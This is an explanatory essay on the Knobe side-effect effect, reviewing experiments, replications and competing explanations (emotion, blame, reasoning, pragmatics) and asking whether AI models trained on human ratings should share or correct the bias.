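# Should AI training preserve or correct the human tendency to call harmful side effects intentional?

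## The chairman cases and the question they raise for AI training

People ordinarily distinguish what someone does intentionally from what someone does by accident, and the distinction affects both everyday blame and criminal punishment. Foreseen side effects, which an agent expects but does not aim at as a goal or a means, are harder to classify. Experiments since 2003 suggest that people tend to judge these side effects more intentional when they are harmful than when they are helpful. This tendency is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect after Joshua Knobe, whose experiments made it known. Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether it is a mistake. The question now matters in practice because developers train language models (the systems behind chatbots) partly on human judgments and have to decide whether a model should share this tendency.

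In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave one of two short stories to each of 78 people in a Manhattan park. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program and the environment suffers, as predicted. The second story replaces "harm" with "help" and one "but" with "and", and is otherwise the same. Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally.

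Knobe worried that the chairman result might be specific to corporations and pollution, so he ran a second pair of cases with 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad to the top of a hill, caring only about taking the hill. He knows that the move will put the soldiers in the line of fire in one version and take them out of it in the other. The results were similar, with 77% calling the harmful effect intentional and 30% the helpful one. Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agent deserved on a scale from 0 to 6. Across the two experiments, the harmful agents got an average of 4.8 in blame and the helpful ones 1.4 in praise, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Most of the later theories start from that correlation, though it doesn't show which judgment influences the other.

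### How well the result holds up

The effect has since held up in much larger tests than the two small samples from one park, which would be weak evidence on their own. In *Does emotion mediate the relationship between an action's moral status and its intentional status?*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2006) gave both chairman cases to 936 volunteers on a website. Among the volunteers, 80.2% said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment and 9.4% said that he intentionally helped it. They served as a comparison group for seven patients with damage to a brain region involved in emotion, most of whom showed the same asymmetry.

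Each volunteer answered both questions, and 72.1% of them showed the asymmetry. So most people will give the two contrasting answers in one sitting, apparently without feeling that they have contradicted themselves. The same figures imply that between 18% and 19% said no to both questions and about 8% said yes to both, so "people" in this literature means a large majority rather than everyone.

The biggest test of the chairman cases comes from *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a project that repeated 28 published psychology findings in dozens of samples from many countries. For this test, 7,982 people rated the cases on a seven-point scale. The mean intentionality rating was 5.34 for the harmful side effect and 2.17 for the helpful one. The difference between these means, the rating gap, was 3.17 points. Psychologists usually express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, which divides it by the typical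 spread of individual answers so that studies with different scales can be compared. A *d* of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. It was 1.45 in Knobe's original data and 1.75 in the replication. Only half of the 28 findings clearly replicated, and this effect was the second largest among them.

About 95% of the 59 samples showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction and none showed a significant reversal, but the size of the effect varied by much more than chance would produce. Some of this variation was associated with whether a sample came from a Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic society, although Klein and colleagues describe the effect as similar in magnitude in both groups of countries. *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, a review of the evidence by Knobe (2010), reports that the effect has also been found in Hindi speakers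 and four-year-olds.

At least one replication attempt failed outright. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh wrote sixteen new stories, eight about harm and eight about help, gave each to 26 Iranian university students, and found the asymmetry in none of them. The small sample doesn't fully explain this, since the lieutenant stories produced a wide gap with only 42 people. But because the stories were new, the result is better evidence about how far the effect extends beyond its standard examples than about the chairman cases. The evidence that most people answer the chairman cases asymmetrically is about as strong as evidence in psychology gets.

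### Why the result was surprising

Before 2003, the usual view was that whether someone acts intentionally depends on their state of mind. Philosophers largely agreed that an action is intentional if the agent's intention causes it, and that the intention rests on the agent's beliefs and desires. Within that framework they disagreed about side effects, with Alfred Mele holding that it is always a mistake to call one intentional and Michael Bratman allowing that it is sometimes correct.

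Psychologists had meanwhile begun to study the folk concept of intentional action, which is the concept as ordinary speakers use it rather than as philosophers or lawyers define it. The main work was a 1997 paper by Bertram Malle and Knobe, which Malle and Nelson (2003) summarize in *Judging Mens Rea* as part of an argument about how courts should understand intention. In the 1997 paper's first study, participants rated how intentional twenty behaviors were, and about half of the participants were given a working definition. Agreement was high and the definition did not affect it, which suggests that people were using a concept they already shared. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality*, by Chandrashekar and colleagues, later repeated this study with samples of 46 and 817 and found the same.

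Malle and Knobe then asked 159 students what it means to say that somebody did something intentionally. Among those who offered more than synonyms, 51% mentioned an intention or decision to act, 39% a belief about the act or its consequences, 27% a desire for some outcome, and 23% awareness of what one is doing. These components covered 96% of the usable definitions, which suggests that few students mentioned whether the act was good or bad.

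A fifth component, skill, emerged only in experiments. In one of them, a man named David flips a coin, wants it to land on tails, and gets tails. When he had no special ability in the story, 3% of readers said he had made it land on tails intentionally, compared with 76% when he had learned to control the coin. Skill made no such difference to whether readers said he had *tried*. In the finished model, a desire for an outcome and a belief that some action will lead to it produce an intention, and the action is intentional if the agent carries out that intention with skill and with awareness of what he is doing.

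On the 1997 model, the chairman does not harm the environment intentionally. He believes that the program will cause harm and knows what he is doing when he approves it, but he has no desire for the harm, so he forms no intention to bring it about. By the same reasoning, the helpful chairman does not help the environment intentionally. The model matches what most people say about help but not what they say about harm. Loosening it so that foresight is enough would not solve the problem, since both chairmen foresaw the result and both would then have acted intentionally. Any rule based only on what the chairman knows and says he cares about must give the same verdict in both cases.

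The clear difference between the stories is that harming the environment breaks a norm most people accept, while helping it does not. A norm here is a moral or conventional standard that gives people a reason to act in a certain way. Knobe concluded that he had been too hasty in his earlier view that people count an effect as intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about. Mele also withdrew his position after reading an early version of the paper.

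### Competence and error

None of this yet shows that the 1997 model is wrong about the concept, because people can understand a concept well and still misapply it. The standard way of making this point comes from linguistics. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (Chomsky, 1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of it in concrete situations. One of its examples is "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is a friend ...". Most people can't make sense of this on first hearing, but it is grammatical. The students recognized a boy, the boy pointed out a man, and English allows one clause to be nested inside another in this way. The sentence is hard to follow because the listener has to hold three unfinished clauses in memory at once. Someone who rejects it as bad English has mistaken that difficulty for a broken rule.

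A person's competence with a concept is their grasp of it, as distinct from how well they apply it on a given occasion. A performance error is a misapplication caused by something outside that grasp, such as emotion or haste. The dispute over the chairman is whether the 82% of people who say he harmed the environment intentionally are revealing how the concept of intentional action works or making a performance error, as Chomsky's listeners do.

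It is much harder to say what would count as an answer. Grammar has an independent theory of the rules, and anyone can work through the nested sentence on paper and see that it is grammatical. For "intentionally", the disputed judgments are a large part of the evidence for the rule. Knobe also notes that researchers mean different things by an underlying competence. Some mean a special-purpose mental capacity that other processes interfere with, some mean a stored set of criteria that people don't always manage to apply, and some mean the answers people would give with enough time and no bias. The philosopher Edouard Machery doubts that the notion of competence is much use here.

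### A rater's answer as training data

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), and the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting pretrained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Finetuning trains it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Much of this training has relied on human ratings. The model produces two answers to the same request, a person marks the better one, and a second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then adjusts the first model toward answers that the second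 one scores highly. Developers also hand some of the rating to other models that work from written guidelines, so somebody has to decide what the guidelines should say.

Developers may want a trained model to match the judgments people actually make (a descriptive target) or the judgments that are correct by some stated standard, whatever most people think (a normative target).

The two targets nearly coincide for many questions, but they differ in the chairman cases. Suppose a user tells a model the harm story and asks whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. The model drafts two answers: yes, because he knew what would happen and went ahead, and no, because the damage was a by-product he wasn't aiming at. A rater prefers the yes, and that preference goes into the training data. Going by the figures from the park and the website, about four in five raters would choose the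 same answer. Most of them would prefer the no for the help story. The developer has to decide whether this pair of preferences is information about what "intentionally" means, which the model should learn, or noise that training should filter out.

Collecting and averaging more ratings, the usual remedy for noise, would not correct the Knobe effect. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person. If the effect is an error, most people make it in the same direction, so more raters would only make the majority look more secure. A developer who wants to correct it needs a standard from outside the ratings, and the available standards conflict. Malle and Nelson point out that some legal thinkers treat any consequence the agent knew about as intended, while others distinguish sharply between knowing and intending. Correcting the effect could therefore mean changing the help answers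 to yes, as the first position implies, or changing the harm answers to no, as the second implies.

What the developer should do depends a good deal on why people answer as they do, and four explanations have received most of the attention. The simplest is that anger at the chairman, or a wish to blame him, distorts a judgment that would otherwise depend only on his state of mind. The pragmatic explanation is that people don't believe he harmed the environment intentionally, but the question is worded so that a flat "no" would sound like an excuse for him. Other researchers defend the answer as a sound inference, because knowingly breaking a norm reveals something about a person's attitude that happening to comply with one does not. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action in Folk Psychology*, argues that people are applying the concept correctly, because a concern with praise and blame has shaped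 it along with the need to predict and explain what others do.

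## The view that emotion or blame distorts the judgment

People who call the chairman's harm intentional may do so because they are angry at him. Malle and Nelson list anger toward a person, along with tiredness, distraction and time pressure, as an outside influence that makes judgments less reliable. Their example is a fighting couple, each of whom believes that everything the other does is intentional and malicious. Both have an ordinary concept of intentional action, but they are furious and would probably judge the same behavior differently when calm. If a milder anger affects readers of the harm story in the same way, their answers are performance errors and the 1997 model needs no revision.

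### From harm to blame to "intentionally"

The philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer thinks that people often blame someone before considering what he knew, what he wanted and what constraints he was under. As Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017) explain his view in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, people have needed to identify wrongdoers quickly, so they blame first and look for mitigating circumstances later. On this view, people have already condemned the chairman when they consider whether he acted intentionally, which makes them more inclined to say that he did. In *Bad acts, blameworthy agents, and intentional actions*, Nadelhoffer (2006) argued that if immorality makes an act look more intentional, jurors will struggle to judge a defendant's state of mind fairly, because serious crimes are immoral as well as illegal.

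Nadelhoffer built on the work of the psychologist Mark Alicke, who proposed in 2000 that people blame someone according to how much control they think he had. They judge this by whether he chose to act, whether his action caused the outcome, and whether he had that outcome in mind and wanted it. But Alicke also proposed that people react immediately to whatever they dislike about the agent or the outcome, and that a strong reaction makes them interpret the evidence in a way that supports the blame they already want to assign. The chairman obviously chose to start the program, and the program obviously caused the damage. Because he says he doesn't care about the damage, the link between it and his mind is doubtful, and calling the harm intentional supplies that link.

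Malle and Nelson suggest two ways emotion might distort the judgment. Hostility may lead people to assume a malevolent desire and full awareness, filling in the missing parts of the 1997 model without checking them. Or anger may already include the belief that somebody did this on purpose, as some theories of emotion hold. Anger left over from one situation could then affect how people judge a stranger in another.

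There is evidence for such effects outside the chairman cases. Díaz and colleagues cite experiments in which people angered by an unrelated task then blamed others more and saw events as somebody's doing when circumstances could have explained them. Angrier mock jurors in a simulated capital trial underestimated mitigating circumstances and were more likely to choose a death sentence. The general idea is still current in moral psychology. Kupfer et al. (2026), reviewing the field in *Mental states*, note that people may reason backward from an outcome to what the agent must have been thinking.

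In the full version of this view, harm makes people angry, anger makes them want to blame someone, and wanting to blame leads them to rate the side effect as more intentional. Alicke's version doesn't require anger. He distinguishes a quick negative evaluation, which may be unemotional, from emotion, which can strengthen that evaluation. Most of the experiments test emotion, so they can refute the full version without refuting Alicke's.

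If anger leads people to call harmful side effects intentional, people who feel less anger should give lower ratings for harm but the usual ratings for help, and making people angrier should raise their harm ratings. If blame has this effect, with or without anger, the gap between harm and help ratings should shrink when nobody blames the agent. If blame distorts a judgment that people would otherwise get right, people who think harder should rate the harm as less intentional, and distracted people should rate it as more intentional.

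### Two studies of patients with brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, helps produce emotional responses and bring them into decisions. People with damage there can have normal intelligence and language but react weakly to things that upset others. Two teams gave such patients side-effect stories and reached opposite conclusions.

In 2006, Young and colleagues tested seven patients, all of whom had abnormal skin conductance responses (the small changes in sweating that accompany emotion) when they looked at disturbing pictures. All seven still said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Two departed from the usual pattern by saying that he had also helped it intentionally, whereas the emotion account predicts that they would stop calling the harm intentional. Both had been injured in childhood, and the four patients injured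 as adults all gave the usual pair of answers.

*Lesion to the vmPFC abolishes intentionality (mis)attribution in the Knobe effect* (Starita, Degni and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that the emotion account predicts. In the study, 11 patients with vmPFC lesions and 23 healthy adults read 20 stories and rated how intentional each side effect was. The healthy adults rated harmful side effects 2.51 points more intentional than helpful ones, while the gap among the patients was 0.73 points. Nearly all of the difference between the groups came from the harmful side effects, which the patients rated as less intentional than the healthy adults did.

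| | Young and colleagues | Starita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 7 | 11 |
| Comparison group | 936 website volunteers | 23 healthy adults |
| Stories | the 2 chairman cases | 10 harmful, 10 helpful |
| Form of answer | yes or no | 0 to 10 |
| Harm: patients | 7 of 7 said yes | 6.98 |
| Harm: comparison group | 80.2% said yes | 8.69 |
| Help: patients | 2 of 7 said yes | 6.25 |
| Help: comparison group | 9.4% said yes | 6.18 |

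The two sets of results on harm may not conflict. Someone who would rate a harm 7 out of 10 for intentionality would presumably answer yes to a yes-or-no question. The seven yes answers are therefore compatible with a weakened tendency that only a finer scale would reveal, and Starita and colleagues criticize the earlier study on this ground.

The help results are harder to reconcile. Most of the 2006 patients denied that the chairman had helped intentionally, while the 2025 patients rated helpful side effects above the middle of the scale. The healthy adults in 2025 did the same, which is odd because few people say that the chairman helped the environment on purpose. In one of the newer stories, a man's antifungal treatment protects someone else's crops, and readers may find it easier to imagine that he meant to do this. The two teams were also partly measuring different things, since the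 2006 pair of stories produces a very wide gap between harm and help and the 2025 set of twenty produces a narrower one. The larger set has the advantage that a person's average over ten ratings is steadier than a single answer.

Both groups of patients were small. Young and colleagues tested seven people, enough to show that the effect survives this kind of damage in most patients but not to rule out that it gets weaker. Starita and colleagues tested eleven and found a smaller gap between ratings of harm and help than in healthy adults, a result that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Their title claims that the damage "abolishes" the effect, but the results don't show this. The patients still rated harm somewhat higher than help, and there were too few of them to distinguish a gap of that size from zero.

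The 2025 study's more direct evidence about emotion is weaker. The patients showed fewer bursts of skin conductance than the healthy adults, but the difference was clear only in the milder stories, not in those about threats to life or health. When the two groups were pooled, people who reported being more stirred up by the grave, harmful stories also rated the harm as more intentional, with a correlation of 0.41. But the patients scored lower on both measures, so pooling could produce a correlation even if arousal made no difference within either group. Starita and colleagues describe these correlations as exploratory and didn't correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

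Evidence from other groups with unusual emotional responses is just as mixed. Starita and colleagues report that people with alexithymia, difficulty processing one's own emotions, show a reduced effect because they give lower ratings for harm. They also cite a study in which adolescents with psychopathic traits, who have deficient moral emotions, showed the usual effect.

### Measuring emotion and inducing it

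In *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015) defended the emotion account against the 2006 result by arguing that the relevant signal comes from the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds strongly to emotional material. The amygdala was undamaged in the 2006 patients. But if an intact amygdala was enough to preserve the effect in those patients, it is unclear why the effect shrank in the 2025 study's patients, whose damage was also in the prefrontal cortex.

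Ngo and colleagues ran three experiments. In one, 16 people whose data were analyzed rated how intentional the side effects were in 40 pairs of stories while in a brain scanner. Afterward, they rated their emotional reaction to each story, how common such behavior is, and how much blame or credit the agent deserved. For harmful side effects, people who reacted more negatively gave higher intentionality ratings, and beliefs about how common the behavior is made no difference. For helpful side effects, emotion made no difference, but people gave lower intentionality ratings when they thought the behavior was rare. In the harm stories, people with more activity in the amygdala also reported stronger negative reactions and gave higher intentionality ratings.

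Emotion is unlikely to explain the whole effect, according to a second experiment with 386 people. It added a chairman who starts a plan to increase revenue, knowing that it will turn the product yellow and not caring about the color. Hardly anyone had feelings about this. If only emotion raised intentionality ratings, the yellow product should have received the lowest ones, but people rated it as more intentional than helping the environment. Something must therefore have lowered the ratings for helping. Ngo and colleagues propose that people are unwilling to give the helpful chairman credit, and in a separate survey 76% of those who read about him viewed him negatively. People may therefore be judging both the harmful and the helpful chairman harshly, with emotion driving only their judgment of the harmful one.

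This evidence about emotion is all correlational. Ngo and colleagues measured how people felt but did not manipulate it. They compared a statistical model in which emotion leads to blame and blame leads to judgments of intentionality with one in which emotion leads to judgments of intentionality and those lead to blame. The first model fitted better, but that can't establish which judgment people made first. Díaz and colleagues add that the amygdala also responds to things that are merely new, and that people who say how harming the environment makes them feel may be reporting disapproval without being upset.

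Díaz and colleagues wanted to test anger because psychopaths and patients with prefrontal damage still get angry, often more than other people, so anger might produce the usual effect in either group. In their first study, 141 people answered a questionnaire about how easily they lose their temper and then judged one of the chairman cases. Among those who read the harm story, more irritable people rated the harm as slightly *less* intentional.

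The second study changed people's mood by having some of its 238 participants describe in detail an event that had made them extremely angry, while the others wrote about their last trip to buy groceries. Both groups then judged both chairmen, and the asymmetry was about the same size in each group. But at least half of the people in each group gave the harm the highest possible rating, so there was little room for anger to raise the ratings.

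For their third study they therefore chose stories in which the agent has a good aim, such as a city planner who fights pollution knowing that his plan will increase unemployment. The typical rating was 6 out of 8, so ratings had room to rise. The 215 participants wrote about something that had made them angry, something that had amused them, or something neutral. Their mood had no detectable effect on how intentional they thought the harm was.

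These last two studies are true experiments, so they provide better evidence about cause than anything in the scanner study. But the anger they produced was mild. By the end of the second study, the typical person in the angry group reported 1 on a scale from 0 to 8. The anger also didn't make people blame the agents more, although other researchers have repeatedly found that anger does, so the writing task may have provoked too little anger to test the theory properly. Still, nobody has yet shown that raising a person's anger widens the gap in these cases, and the full chain depends on that effect.

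### Blame without anger

In all three studies, Díaz and colleagues found that people who blamed the agent more also rated the harm as more intentional, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.68. They conclude that a wish to blame may influence the judgment even though anger does not, which is the version of the theory that Alicke allows for.

Like the correlation in Knobe's first experiments, these results don't show which judgment influences the other. In *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, Guglielmo and Malle (2010) looked for the distortion. In four studies they varied how much the agent wanted the side effect, and intentionality judgments followed that desire in both moral and nonmoral cases. Malle's authorship is notable because he had been one of the first to suggest that blame biases these judgments. A defender of the bias view could answer that blame affects how much desire people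 see in the agent. Ngo and colleagues suggest something like this, though they have no direct evidence for it.

A better test uses side effects that are bad but not very blameworthy. *Assessing the Knobe Effect in Autistic and Non-Autistic Individuals* (Hernández-Conde and Vicente, 2025), which compares 99 autistic and 99 non-autistic adults, includes such a case. A mayor installs new street furniture to make a city look modern, knowing that it will make the city uglier (or, in the other version, more beautiful) and not caring. Among autistic readers of the uglier version, 85% said the mayor had worsened the city's appearance intentionally, but only 27% thought he had done the wrong thing, so at least 58% called the effect intentional without condemning the decision. Only 31% of those who read the other version said he had improved the city's appearance intentionally. The asymmetry was therefore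 large even though few readers blamed the mayor.

The non-autistic group's answers fit the blame account better. In that group, 65% said the mayor had made the city uglier intentionally and 52% disapproved. The gap between the two versions of the story was about half as wide as among autistic readers. Of the three kinds of side effect in the study (harm to the environment, false beliefs among voters, and ugliness), the ones that drew more blame from this group also had a wider gap. Blame may well contribute to the effect, but the autistic readers' answers show that a large gap can appear with little blame.

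The two groups gave similar answers to the chairman cases. Among autistic participants, 92% called the harm intentional and 13% the help, compared with 82% and 12% of the others. Hernández-Conde and Vicente had expected a larger effect in the autistic group, because earlier studies suggest that autistic people have more trouble separating intended outcomes from incidental ones. Their comparison doesn't isolate autism well, because the autistic participants were native English speakers on a paid survey site, while the others were mostly Spanish speakers from three universities who read the stories in English. In a separate check, 39 people also sorted similar stories by whether the outcome was a side effect or a means to something else, and got about a quarter wrong. Some people who call a side effect "intentional" may therefore have misread the story, which would make their answer a comprehension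 error.

### Slower and more careful answers

If the harm judgment is a quick reaction that better thinking would correct, careful thinkers should be less prone to it. Pinillos, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Philosophy's new challenge*, argued that they are. They gave people a short test made of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who did better on the test were less likely to give the asymmetric pair of answers. Pinillos and colleagues concluded that ordinary people come closer to the traditional philosophers' view when they judge under better conditions. However, Ngo and colleagues looked for the same correlation in their own samples and did not find it.

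*How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* (Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the claim. In the study, 172 people, most of them young, rated how intentional either eight harmful or eight helpful side effects were, on a scale from 0 to 7. The average ratings were 5.23 for harmful side effects and 2.82 for helpful ones. People who took longer over the harmful side effects tended to rate them as less intentional (a correlation of −0.41), as did people who described themselves as rational or open-minded thinkers (correlations of about −0.3). None of these measures was related to the ratings of helpful side effects.

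The participants also judged eight syllogisms, short logical arguments whose conclusions sound true but don't follow. Performance on these did not significantly predict the ratings, although the correlation of −0.20 was in the same direction. This is a problem for the claim about better thinkers, because the syllogisms were the study's only test of how well people reason, while the two thinking-style scales rely on how people describe themselves. Response time is also hard to interpret, because people answer quickly when they find a question easy and slowly when they are torn, and people who are torn tend to choose a number nearer the middle. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say reasoning caused the lower ratings, because they didn't manipulate it.

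In another study, much the same team tried to make some people rely on intuition (Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues, 2025, *The Dual Process model*). These people had to hold a pattern of dots in memory while they rated how intentional side effects were, from 0 to 7. In a second experiment, the distracted group also had to answer within six seconds. The researchers reasoned that distracted people rely more on intuition, so they should have rated harmful side effects as more intentional and helpful ones as less intentional.

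Only the second half of the prediction came true. In the second experiment, ratings for help fell from 2.84 without a memory task to 1.89 with the harder pattern and 1.71 with the easier one. Ratings for harm rose from 4.97 to 5.46 and 5.13, respectively, but these changes were too small to be statistically reliable. Help ratings also fell in the first experiment, which had no time limit, while harm ratings stayed about the same. Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that the harm ratings were already too high to rise much, but this is not very convincing because 4.97 is two points below the maximum.

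The researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so this is better evidence about cause than the Bologna correlations, although they then dropped participants who failed the memory task or missed the deadline, all of whom came from the distracted groups. Distraction widened the rating gap from 2.14 points to 3.56 with the harder pattern, which suggests that the effect is smaller when people can think. But about two thirds of the change came from the helpful side effects. People with time to think were more willing to say that the agent had *helped* intentionally, which takes them further from the 1997 model, on which neither side effect is intentional. A developer who gave raters more time, hoping that fewer would call the chairman's harm intentional, might find that more of them called his help intentional.

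### Would dependence on emotion make the judgment a mistake?

Even if the emotion account had passed every test, and people without strong feelings saw no difference between the two chairmen, it would not follow that everyone else was wrong. Someone who feels a jolt of fear at a snake has noticed a danger, and a companion who feels nothing is not a better judge of that danger. Emotion may likewise be how people register that the chairman has done something seriously bad. Whether that badness should count toward "intentionally" is a separate question. If it should, the emotion provides relevant information, and if it shouldn't, a calm person who took the badness into account would be making the same mistake. Showing that people are in error therefore requires showing that the badness is irrelevant, which findings about emotion cannot do.

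When Starita and colleagues call their patients "paradoxically more accurate", they assume without argument that the side effects were unintentional. On that assumption, an accurate judge would give intentionality ratings close to zero. The patients' ratings for harm averaged almost 7, which is closer to zero than the healthy adults' 8.69 but still far from it, and their ratings for help were no more accurate than anyone else's. Healthy adults also rated harms to life or health as much less acceptable than milder harms such as a ruined reputation (1.17 against 2.75 out of 10), while the patients failed to distinguish between them (2.53 and 2.93). Starita and colleagues treat this smaller gap as a deficit, so they need a further reason to treat the smaller gap between the patients' intentionality ratings for harm and help as an improvement.

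Anger about something that happened last month carries no information about the chairman, so nearly everybody would call it an error if that anger raised the harm ratings, whatever their theory of what "intentionally" means. Díaz and colleagues tested whether such anger raises the ratings and found no effect. The anger was mild, so their result doesn't prove that such distortion never happens, but their study is the fairest test so far of the claim that emotion distorts the judgment.

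The inference from reflection has a similar gap, because reflection can introduce a theory as well as remove a bias. When people think harder about a sentence, they sometimes "correct" perfectly good English because they remember a school rule against ending with a preposition. Similarly, a careful reader who decides that the chairman can't have harmed the environment intentionally, because he didn't want to, may have returned to the concept he started with or replaced it with a tidier one. Careful readers' movement toward the philosophers' answer is evidence that the initial judgment was mistaken only if the philosophers were right about the ordinary concept, and the chairman cases put that in doubt.

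The theory holds up best in the version that doesn't require anger. If people want to blame the chairman without feeling angry at him, that is consistent with both the correlations and the experiments on mood, and it would count as a bias if the wish formed before they considered what he thought and felt. But they may also blame him because they have just read that he was told about the damage and didn't care. Judgments of blame and intentionality would then rise together because both depend on his attitude, without either distorting the other.

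## The view that people do not mean what their answers say

On Nadelhoffer's and Alicke's accounts, someone who says that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally believes it, even if a wish to blame him helped produce the belief. In two short papers in 2004, Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested instead that people who give this answer may not believe it, and that they give it because "no" would sound like an excuse.

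### How a true answer can sound like an excuse

Their proposal, the pragmatic account, relies on the difference between what a sentence literally means and what a speaker suggests by choosing it. Someone who says "I ate some of the cake" suggests that some is left, although the sentence would still be true if they had eaten all of it. The philosopher Paul Grice called such suggestions conversational implicatures. A speaker can cancel an implicature without self-contradiction, as in "I ate some of the cake. All of it, actually." This is a standard test for telling an implicature from part of a word's meaning.

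When people ask "Did she do that intentionally?", they often want to know whether she is to blame. "She didn't do it intentionally" is therefore a common excuse, and listeners will assume that the speaker doesn't blame her unless they hear otherwise. Suppose that someone with exactly the concept in the 1997 model reads the harm story. This reader concludes that the chairman didn't cause the damage intentionally, but also that he is to blame, because he knew about the damage and went ahead. The reader can answer only yes or no. "No" would be true, but it would seem to excuse the chairman, so the reader says yes.

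Nothing similar happens with the help story, as long as people think knowingly causing harm is enough for blame but knowingly causing a benefit is not enough for credit. A reader who says the chairman didn't help the environment intentionally suggests that he deserves no credit, which the reader already believes.

If Adams and Steadman are right, people may have a sound belief about whether a side effect was intentional but misreport it in their answers. This isn't strictly a performance error, because nobody has misapplied the concept. Florian Cova's 2016 review of the experiments, *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, also separates people who misapply the concept from people who don't believe what they say. The difference matters to a developer because rewording the question may not help much if blame distorts what raters believe, but a better question should bring out what they already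 think if they are only avoiding an unwelcome suggestion.

People who worry that a true statement will mislead usually add to it rather than say something false, which makes the pragmatic account harder to accept. In conversation, they can easily say "not intentionally, but he knew perfectly well". The account is therefore most plausible as a criticism of questions that don't let people add that he knew.

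### Asking without the word

In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* (2004), Knobe accepted that his earlier evidence was open to this explanation. He chose the phrase "in order to" as a way to find out what people think without using the word "intentionally". Philosophers widely accept that only intentional actions can be explained by the agent's reasons. If a man gets up for a beer and trips on the way to the refrigerator, it is wrong to say "He tripped in order to get a beer", because he didn't trip intentionally.

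Knobe gave 77 people in a Manhattan park one of the two chairman stories and asked how the sentence "The chairman harmed [or helped] the environment in order to increase profits" sounded, on a scale from −3 (sounds wrong) to +3 (sounds right). The average was +0.6 for "harmed" and −1 for "helped". Telling a researcher that a sentence sounds wrong doesn't excuse anyone, so the implicature that worried Adams and Steadman can't easily explain the difference. But +0.6 is only slightly favorable, so pragmatic pressure may still have widened the gap in the original experiment.

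Knobe ran a second experiment with 63 people. He asked some of them whether the chairman had harmed or helped the environment intentionally, and the others whether it was his *intention* to do so. For the harm story, 87% of those asked the first question said he had acted intentionally, but only 29% of those asked the second said harming the environment was his intention. For the help story, the figures were 20% and 0%.

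Knobe wanted to know whether people think the chairman had an intention to cause harm, but the result is also hard for the pragmatic account to explain. "It wasn't his intention to harm the environment" sounds at least as much like an excuse as "he didn't harm it intentionally", yet about seven in ten of those asked denied the intention. Defenders of the account have to explain why people worry about excusing the chairman when the question uses "intentionally" but not when it uses "intention". Only about sixteen people answered each version of the question, but the difference is too big to put down to chance.

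The asymmetry also appears where there is little to blame anyone for. Cova describes a story in which a company's new program will raise profits but decrease sales in New Jersey, and the chairperson doesn't care about sales there. Most people said that the chairperson decreased those sales intentionally. When the program would increase them instead, most said that the chairperson did not do so intentionally. Yet people didn't assign more blame for the decrease than praise for the increase. The autistic readers who thought that the mayor had made his city uglier intentionally, but didn't think he had done wrong, are also hard for this view to explain, because people who don't blame the mayor have no reason to avoid answering "no".

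### Offering more than yes and no

Guglielmo and Malle had a slightly different suspicion, that people may say yes because it is the closest available answer to what they think, which is that the chairman harmed the environment willingly or recklessly. In the last two of the six studies in *Can Unintended Side Effects be Intentional?*, they let people choose from several descriptions of what the agent had done. Cova reports that the options were that the chairman "willingly", "knowingly", "intentionally" or "purposefully" harmed the environment, and that participants had to say which were correct and most accurate. Of the participants, 86% chose "knowingly" and only 1% chose "intentionally".

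The drop from 82% to 1% is weaker evidence against taking the original answers literally than it looks, because people can choose one description as the most accurate without rejecting the others. Hardly anyone would pick "animal" as the best description of a poodle, though people do think poodles are animals. The harm story states that the chairman knew about the damage, so "knowingly" is the safest choice even for a reader who thinks "intentionally" is also true.

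Cova tested the method on a case that should be uncontroversial. He rewrote the harm story so that harming the environment was the chairman's means of getting what he wanted, rather than a side effect. Most philosophical theories count an agent's chosen means as intentional, but people given Guglielmo and Malle's options still rarely chose "intentionally". It is much easier to believe that the task fails to detect intentional actions than that ordinary speakers don't think people use their chosen means intentionally, which would challenge far more than the theory of side effects.

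So the 1% doesn't measure how many people think the harm was intentional. The preference for "knowingly" still shows that people have a more exact word for what the chairman did and will use it when they can. A yes-or-no question, or a choice between two drafts that answer yes and no, doesn't let them use it.

### The attempt to cancel the effect

If people say "intentionally" only to avoid excusing the chairman, they should stop when they can blame him in some other way. Adams and Steadman tested this in 2007, as did Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski, but neither pair eliminated the effect. In *How to cancel the Knobe effect* (2021), Lindauer and Southwood argued that the earlier attempts hadn't let people condemn the chairman strongly enough.

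One experiment had three groups of participants, all using a seven-point scale. The first group read the help story and rated the statement that the chairman didn't intentionally help the environment. The second read the harm story and rated the matching statement about harm. The first group agreed more than the second, which is the usual asymmetry. The third group also read the harm story, but rated a longer statement, that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment but did so knowingly, is morally responsible and deserves blame. This group agreed about as much as the first. People were apparently willing to deny that the harm was intentional once they had a strong enough way to condemn him.

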